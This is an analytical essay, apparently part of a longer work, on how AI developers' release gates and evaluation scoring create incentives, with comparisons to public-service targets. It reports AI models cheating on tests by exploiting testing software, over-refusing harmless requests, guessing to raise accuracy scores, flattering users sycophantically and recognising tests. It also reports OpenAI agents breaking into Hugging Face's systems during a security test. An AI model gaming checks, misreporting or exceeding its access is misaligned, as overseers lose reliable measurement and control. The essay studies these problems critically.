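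Auditing China's ministries would not have uncovered this, because the changes were made inside the Bank. Only the compiler of an index can change a weight, a definition or the list of cities surveyed, and it can give a technical reason for doing so. When scores are close together, a small change of this kind can move an economy several places. Business Ready, the index that replaced *Doing Business*, first appeared in 2024 and scores economies by topic without an overall ranking.

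## How AI developers use evaluation suites as release gates, and respond to them

Unlike the World Bank, which ranked other people's work, an AI developer tests its own product. It chooses the tests, runs them, decides what result counts as dangerous and then decides whether to release the model. An *evaluation suite* is the set of tests a developer runs on a model, before or after release. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safety-behaviour tests measure how the model behaves, such as how often it answers a request for such help.

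### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for turning test results into decisions. Under all three sets of rules, a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and the developer can release it once those are in place.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and specialists investigate further if the scores are high. The company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. A staff committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, so no test score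 automatically determines whether a model is released.

OpenAI had not finished its rules for the upper threshold, Critical, when it came to need them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level.

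OpenAI has since added more stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release to outsiders. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with a stricter policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide the safeguards in time. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four capability thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with new types, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research.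 Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that weighs test results, safeguards and benefits. Its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the company may go ahead. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning" tests, each with an alert threshold intended to flag a model before it reaches the level. It then prepares safeguards, and one of its governance bodies reviews a safety case before release.

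Lawmakers have built on these voluntary documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they set beforehand.

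The law has therefore made some of the procedure compulsory but left developers to choose most of the pass marks. This gives developers a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of documents that regulators can enforce. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, and says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the most catastrophic risks. That explanation is reasonable, and it is so far only a prediction that fines will make voluntary promises vaguer.

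### Targets, change measures and penalties in the frameworks

The frameworks contain the same types of indicator as the star ratings and school league tables, though often with the incentives reversed.

| Type | Example in AI | Result that suits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High level | A score below the threshold |
| Change measure | Anthropic's check on whether AI progress has doubled its earlier rate | Little acceleration |
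| Error penalty | The share of harmful requests that a model answers; fines for failing to report incidents | Few recorded errors |

Below, a parallel with public services is called *demonstrated* if a documented case in AI shows it, *suggested* if the facts fit it but have other plausible explanations, and *only predicted* if its only support is reasoning about incentives.

#### Capability thresholds as targets

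A capability threshold works like the hypothetical hospital's limit on its death rate. The organisation wants to stay below it, so one would expect results to crowd just under it. For AI, this effect is only a prediction, and the method used on emergency departments could hardly detect it. That method needs a very large number of results, whereas a developer releases a handful of major models a year and combines many tests with expert judgement to decide whether each one is below the threshold.

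Developers also set themselves goals. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the programme used for comparison and judged the result. A weaker bounty programme would have made the goal easier to reach, although nothing published indicates that Anthropic weakened it.

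#### Comparison with earlier models

Developers often decide how much testing a new model needs by comparing it with an older one. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because the comparison is with models already analysed, rather than with the previous release, small gains add up until they require a new analysis. If each release were 10 per cent more capable than the last, on some suitable scale, comparisons with the previous release would never show a gain of more than 10 per cent, but the total gain after eight releases would be 114 per cent. Anthropic still has to judge what counts as "significantly" more capable.

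Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a more demanding measure of change. Anthropic will consider it crossed in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled, or can be expected to double, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

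Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Progress in AI multiplies, so if an ordinary year improves matters by a factor of g, a year at k times the usual rate improves them by

gᵏ.

In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. At double that rate of progress, the factor would be 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is an easier condition to meet, because twice the input might not produce twice the progress.

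Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to settle a case raised in discussion. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but an outsider sees no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown and the speedup from AI might go on cancelling each other out. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

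The revision made the threshold harder to cross in one respect, and in August Anthropic reported that its models had not crossed it. METR, a non-profit in California that assesses AI risk, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

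Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This uncertainty is as large as in the North Carolina school scores. If the earlier pace meant a 9-fold improvement in a year, a speed-up of 1.3 would mean a 17-fold improvement and a speed-up of 3 would mean a 729-fold one. A threshold of 2 lies in the middle of the plausible range, so the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

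The result also depends on which models the analyst counts. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Only the developer has the full set of models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic showed METR its data but removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

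On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the difference matters because, for example, the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold.

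This case at most suggests a parallel with public bodies that negotiate favourable baselines. Anthropic redefined a measure shortly before reporting on it, but it explained the change openly and still declared the threshold met four months later under the revised wording. Companies can also be penalised for misleading investors, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be candid in a prospectus.

#### Harmful answers and fines

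To test safety behaviour, developers typically give a model a set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. The easiest way to reduce that number is to make the model refuse more often. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the effects of a poison and ten of them intend to use it on someone. A model that refuses everyone gives no harmful answers, but it also fails to help the other 990, such as nurses, parents and novelists. Surgeons can similarly protect their records by refusing the sickest patients. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused harmless requests. This suggests avoidance, but the models may instead have judged the requests poorly. Developers now commonly measure unnecessary refusals as well, which makes blanket refusal less attractive.

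A developer can also make the test easier. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, points out that the success rate of jailbreaks depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the answers and what defences are in place. Developers choose different conditions, so a model with a reported success rate of 1 per cent may be easier to jailbreak than another company's model with a rate of 3 per cent.

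California's fine for failing to report an incident is a penalty for concealment, like the additional penalty in the example of the nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug. By the same formula, if an incident has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light even if the developer doesn't report it, a $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only if the bad publicity would cost less than $250,000. A large developer could easily lose more than that. But a cover-up would also damage its reputation if people discovered it, and that risk may deter concealment much more than the fine does.

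### Why a low score can pay

Schools and hospitals usually gain from high scores, so teachers drill pupils for tests and clerks make records look better. An AI developer often gains from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one brings delay, expensive safeguards or restrictions on customers. The developer is then tempted to put too little effort into testing the model, and has no reason to train it on the test questions.

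*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. A model's score depends heavily on it, as in this invented example of 100 hacking tasks with a danger threshold of 50.

| How the evaluators run the model | Tasks solved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 30 | Below the threshold |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 45 | Below the threshold |
| Step-by-step reasoning and software tools | 60 | Above it |
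| The same, keeping the best of several attempts | 75 | Above it |

All four scores are accurate. Unless the model has seen the answers, better elicitation can only reveal ability it already has, so a low score may reflect a weak model or weak testing. Mistakes in elicitation therefore tend to lower the score, which favours release. The closest parallel in health care is a hospital that finds fewer blood clots because it orders fewer scans.

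There is documented evidence that elicitation has been weak, but not that anyone weakened it to get low scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because staff wanted to improve the elicitation, which a company trying to get low scores would not do.

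The same month, Anthropic dropped a rule that it should spend 1 per cent of a model's computing power on elicitation, and required instead that its efforts match those it expects from potential attackers. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The new elicitation standard is closer to the real danger, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed percentage.

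The shortfall in testing has been demonstrated, but the claim that release gates cause it is only a prediction. Researchers could test that claim by comparing a developer's effort on dangerous-capability tests with its effort on the benchmarks it uses in advertising. If the developer routinely gave the same model more attempts and better tools on the advertising benchmarks, a lack of skill would not easily explain the difference. Models may also perform below their ability if they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such recognition is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

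Developers can point to rules that guard against weak elicitation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI is supposed to use the best available tools to test versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, to approximate what a real attacker could get from them. The European code of practice also requires signatories to keep the risk of weak elicitation low.

The recent conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that neither company wants only a low evaluation score. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, which it had never done with a model before, and Anthropic declared that its own research threshold had been met.

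In cybersecurity, however, developers can sell a dangerous capability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model designed to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. A Critical rating can help sell such a model to security firms. The incentive to score low is probably stronger for biological weapons, because the most dangerous abilities in that field have few legitimate customers.

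A test can rule out a capability only while models do badly on it, so even careful testing stops giving reassurance as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The more a verdict depends on judgement, the more the developer's interests can influence it, consciously or not.

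### GPT-4o and the missing test

Developers want good scores on safety-behaviour tests, as organisations usually do on performance indicators. The familiar danger is that they neglect what no test measures.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results.

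OpenAI also tentatively attributed the sycophancy to training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a new practice, since people may prefer answers that agree with them. This seems to have weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the update improved a measured quality but worsened an unmeasured one, which is output distortion. OpenAI could not have detected this from its trial with users, because flattery improved the results there too.

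This case therefore demonstrates output distortion in a release decision, but it is a single case and rests largely on the developer's own account. It also resembles the Bristol Eye Hospital case in that professionals could see a problem that the figures did not show. OpenAI later said that it had made the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The new tests cover only the failure that OpenAI now knows about, while letting behavioural concerns block a release could also catch a future failure of a different kind, provided that managers defer to testers' impressions when a launch date is close.

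### Private variants on a public ranking

A developer can raise its score without improving its models by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking.

A few large companies could test several private variants on the Arena before a launch and choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. The large companies also received far more data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for less than 30 per cent. In their experiments, training on even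 a limited amount of such data could raise performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112 per cent.

The website's operators disputed parts of the study, replying that they invite every developer to submit more models and that they do not treat one company unfairly when another chooses to test more variants. The statistical problem remains even if every developer may test as many variants as it likes, because a company that publishes the best of 27 scores still benefits more from luck than a company that tested once.

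Selection among variants has thus been demonstrated on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that does not decide whether a model may be released. For release gates it is only predicted, and it would not always be harmful. A developer that trains five versions and releases the one that behaves most safely is doing what the gate is meant to encourage. The problem arises when one version passes by chance and is no safer than the others. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer would have to select for low scores instead, for example by relying on the lowest of several runs.

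### The pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

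Anthropic argued that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also presented the change as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the new policy does require Risk Reports, which the old one did not.

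The argument depends on two disputed points. The first is whether a pause by a leading company would leave its rivals' behaviour unchanged or put pressure on them and on governments to follow. The second is how much a promise was worth if the company could withdraw it just when keeping it might become expensive. Such a promise is most useful in that situation, because a company doesn't need a pledge to take precautions that cost it little.

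*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions already warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that readers could easily have thought the commitment was binding. This reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word better than it answers the concern about incentives, because a release gate that the company can change protects outsiders only as much as the company's intentions do.

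This shows that the party facing a target can change it. Whether the change was gaming is disputed, because the stated reason is serious and nobody has shown that Anthropic was about to fail a test. The English health service has no close equivalent, because the government set the waiting-time target, though hospital managers might argue for an easier one. Not all of Anthropic's revisions have loosened the rules. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI research, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company in the public interest, the power to request outside reviews.

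### When rivals release similar models

All three developers allow themselves to take their competitors into account. OpenAI added a clause on this in April 2025, which AI News covered in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warns more generally that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

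Anthropic's version consists of promises that depend on what it knows about its rivals. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
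| Strong evidence shows that all rivals with highly capable models can contain catastrophic risk | To delay as needed until its safeguards match theirs |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind, with weak or unknown safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, and it may describe the most common situation in a close race between secretive companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about rivals, so it remains free to continue when it is uncertain. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution to the risk relatively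 small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

The argument for such clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available without them. If a rival's unprotected model already gives a terrorist everything he needs, OpenAI prevents few attacks by restricting its own. This argument applies more to misuse than to other dangers, because a model that might sabotage its developer's work is no safer when another company has a similar one.

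The clauses also make one company's standard depend on another's. Suppose three developers protect their models at levels of 90, 80 and 40 on some common scale. OpenAI's condition would allow the first two to drop as far as 41. The developer that promised least would then set the standard for all three, without having to persuade anyone that 40 was safe. This effect is only a prediction. Developers would have to announce any adjustment under OpenAI's clause, so its use should be visible, but a developer that expects to use it might set a lower standard from the start.

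RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies would not lose business. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. As with other capability tests, a developer that wanted to stay below a perplexity-based threshold would benefit from a poor result.

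### Gates that held

In November 2026 OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Since July the company had begun to require stronger evidence, throughout training, that its models behave as intended. It accepts that the new requirements slow releases but says they give it more confidence to proceed safely. RBC-Ukraine reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models to concentrate on safety.

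The decision to hold the model back is evidence that such gates can affect releases. It is weaker evidence that written thresholds do, because those in the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* concern capabilities, while OpenAI attributed the delay to its safety standards in general. The decision may therefore have depended more on the judgement of OpenAI's leaders than on any fixed threshold.

The circumstances were also unusual. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described that incident and the early evidence about Astra as adding urgency to the company's work on safeguards. Another failure so soon afterwards would have been very damaging. Bevan and Hamblin's evidence on public reporting suggests that organisations are strongly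 motivated by fear for their reputation, but one case cannot show whether the gate would hold if there had been no recent incident, a competitor was about to launch and the model had only narrowly failed.

Anthropic took a similar step nine months after dropping its pledge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

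The pause came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met, so the threshold may have contributed to it. Amodei explained the pause by saying that the company had raised the standard it required before training a new generation of models. Anthropic had also changed its own rules in February, but this time it made them stricter.

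## How AI models respond to the scoring

Unlike a manager, an AI model can game a target without knowing what the target is or what will happen if it misses it. Developers train models partly by trial and error. The model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any habit that raises the scores can take hold, even if the developer never wanted it and the model contains nothing like a plan.

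Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of getting a certain kind of question right. At first it guesses half the time and writes "I don't know" the other half. A right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, so guesses average 0.2 points and "I don't know" averages 0. In a simple version of training, each round multiplies the odds of guessing by e^d, where d is the difference between the two averages. After 20 rounds the odds have grown 55-fold and the model guesses 98 per cent of the time. The difference in scores alone causes this change, although the result looks like a student bluffing in an exam.

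AI models are only partly comparable to managers. A chief executive can change course on the day a ministry announces a new target, but a model's habits come largely from its training. A new release test does not change those habits until the developer trains the model on it or uses it to choose between versions. Fines and public shame affect the developer rather than the model. Bevan and Hood's types, from saints to rational maniacs, depend on motives, and it is unclear what would count as a motive in a model. Researchers have an advantage over hospital auditors because they can ask the same model the same question thousands of times and change only the scoring rule.

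An AI model's situation is more like a manager's when its instructions include the scoring rule or when it recognises that it is being tested, because its behaviour can then depend directly on the scoring.

### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the scoring of tests to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs p points. A model that is right with probability c expects to earn

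c − p(1 − c)

by answering. This is more than zero only if

c > p / (1 + p).

The table applies the rule to two invented models taking a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 30 per cent chance of being right. One model leaves those 40 blank, and the other guesses at all of them.

| Penalty p | Answering pays above a confidence of | Score of the model that abstains | Expected score of the model that guesses |
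|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 72 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 44 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −12 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −180 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent bar in one place, but its own formula gives 3.)

Most tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential rankings use or that have become rankings themselves, and nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading scale on which an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

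*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this research, shows how accuracy scoring can affect a comparison between two models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini each answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
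| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would pick o4-mini, which makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from guessing rather than knowledge. When both models were instructed always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent.

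Scoring only partly explains models' errors. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, their simplified model implies an error rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20 per cent. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but right-or-wrong marking discourages abstaining. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so the paper is partly a developer's account of faults in its own product, although anyone can check the arithmetic.

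### What models do when they know the penalty

If the instructions state the penalty, a model could in principle adjust its guessing, as students do. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models in February 2026. They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with the remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the remedy |
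|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score when errors are penalized. A developer competing on accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the remedy out, although the experiment does not show that any developer has done so.

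The models abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Smaller models seem to respond even less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. The instructions set a confidence threshold, such as 75 per cent, below which the model should abstain. At the 75 per cent threshold, all 12 versions scored worse than a model that always abstained.

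Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". Average abstention rose from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the bar from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, but the models were already abstaining on 93 per cent of questions at the lower bar, so it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise, as it should have, but it fell by 5.5 points. Some models also declined a question at a low bar and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

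Misjudging their own knowledge was only part of the models' difficulty. In another test, Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare that number with the bar. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the bar and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison but still hardly adjusted to the bar when deciding about their own answers.

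A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without fully following the stated rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, given no confidence threshold, answered only when its confidence was at least about 39 per cent, the threshold that a penalty of about 0.6 for a wrong answer would set. When given a threshold, the model followed it only partly because it gave too little weight to its own confidence.

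If a model abstains more often after a test introduces a penalty, an evaluator cannot conclude that the penalty caused the change, because the model may have responded to the wording that offered it the option to abstain. To tell which caused it, the evaluator has to vary the penalty while keeping the wording the same.

Moon also trained one of the small models, OLMo 3, to follow stated bars. After training with bars of 50 and 90 per cent, the model answered 31 per cent of questions at the 50 per cent bar but only 17 per cent at an easier bar of 30 per cent, which it had not seen before. At 75 per cent, it answered 1 per cent of questions, but more than 93 per cent once Moon added a sentence asking for a short reply. Training had evidently tied abstention to the wording of the prompt. Training with four bars instead of two made the model answer less as the bar rose, but the added sentence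 still undid its caution. The same method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these failures do not rule out teaching the rule through training.

### Refusing harmless requests

The same arithmetic applies to penalties for harmful answers. Suppose a model earns 1 point for helping with a harmless request, gets nothing for refusing and loses p points for helping with a harmful request. Answering then raises its expected score only if the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + p). In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 people asking about a poison intend to use it on someone. If the penalty is above 99 points, the model scores higher by refusing all 1,000 than by answering them all.

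If a test counts only harmful answers, refusing always scores at least as well as answering. On an accuracy test, by contrast, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. A model trained on both kinds of test might present guesses about history as fact and refuse to discuss household chemicals.

Evaluators can tell whether safety training has gone too far only if they measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a large set of models, and those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. This trade-off is not fixed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested separate programs that screen the inputs and outputs of one of Anthropic's models. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent,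 while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the programs guarded mainly against a narrow range of dangerous subjects. The results suggest that identifying harmful requests more accurately can block more of them with few extra refusals of harmless ones, which a heavier penalty for harmful answers cannot do.

Moon's results show excessive caution on factual questions as well. With a bar of 50 per cent and the "I abstain" line, the small models answered only 7 per cent of questions. A separate program took the models' own estimates of whether they were right and corrected them against known answers. It answered 46 per cent of the same questions and got 71 per cent of those right, so the models had declined many questions worth answering. Moon also cites research by Che and colleagues in which training with penalties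 could make a model abstain from everything.

### Cheating and the meaning of a score

Models can also raise their scores by exploiting the test itself. Ulurmak and Kurban cite cases documented by METR in which leading models exploited the testing software or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. They point out that these cases come from particular tasks and set-ups and so do not show how common cheating is.

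Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. Suppose a model takes 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluators drop those tasks and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model would therefore fall below a 50 per cent threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two, although its ability is the same in each case.

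In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under the second and third estimates but not under the first. Unlike the noise in school test scores, this uncertainty would not shrink if METR ran the same tasks more often, because it comes from a disagreement about what counts as success.

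How cheating should be scored depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count it as failure. On a test of hacking ability, breaking into the testing software to steal the answers may be a sign of the danger the test is meant to detect, so counting it as failure could make the model look safer than it is. Cheating also hides what the model could have done honestly. A developer that decided how to score cheating after seeing the results could choose the method that gave the result it wanted.

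This case shows that cheating can make a capability estimate unusable for judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but it is not evidence that a cheated score has led any developer to release a model.

### When a model recognises a test

English hospitals knew when the government would measure emergency waits, so they could bring in extra staff for that period. A model has to infer from clues, such as an artificial situation, that it is being tested, and this recognition is called *evaluation awareness*.

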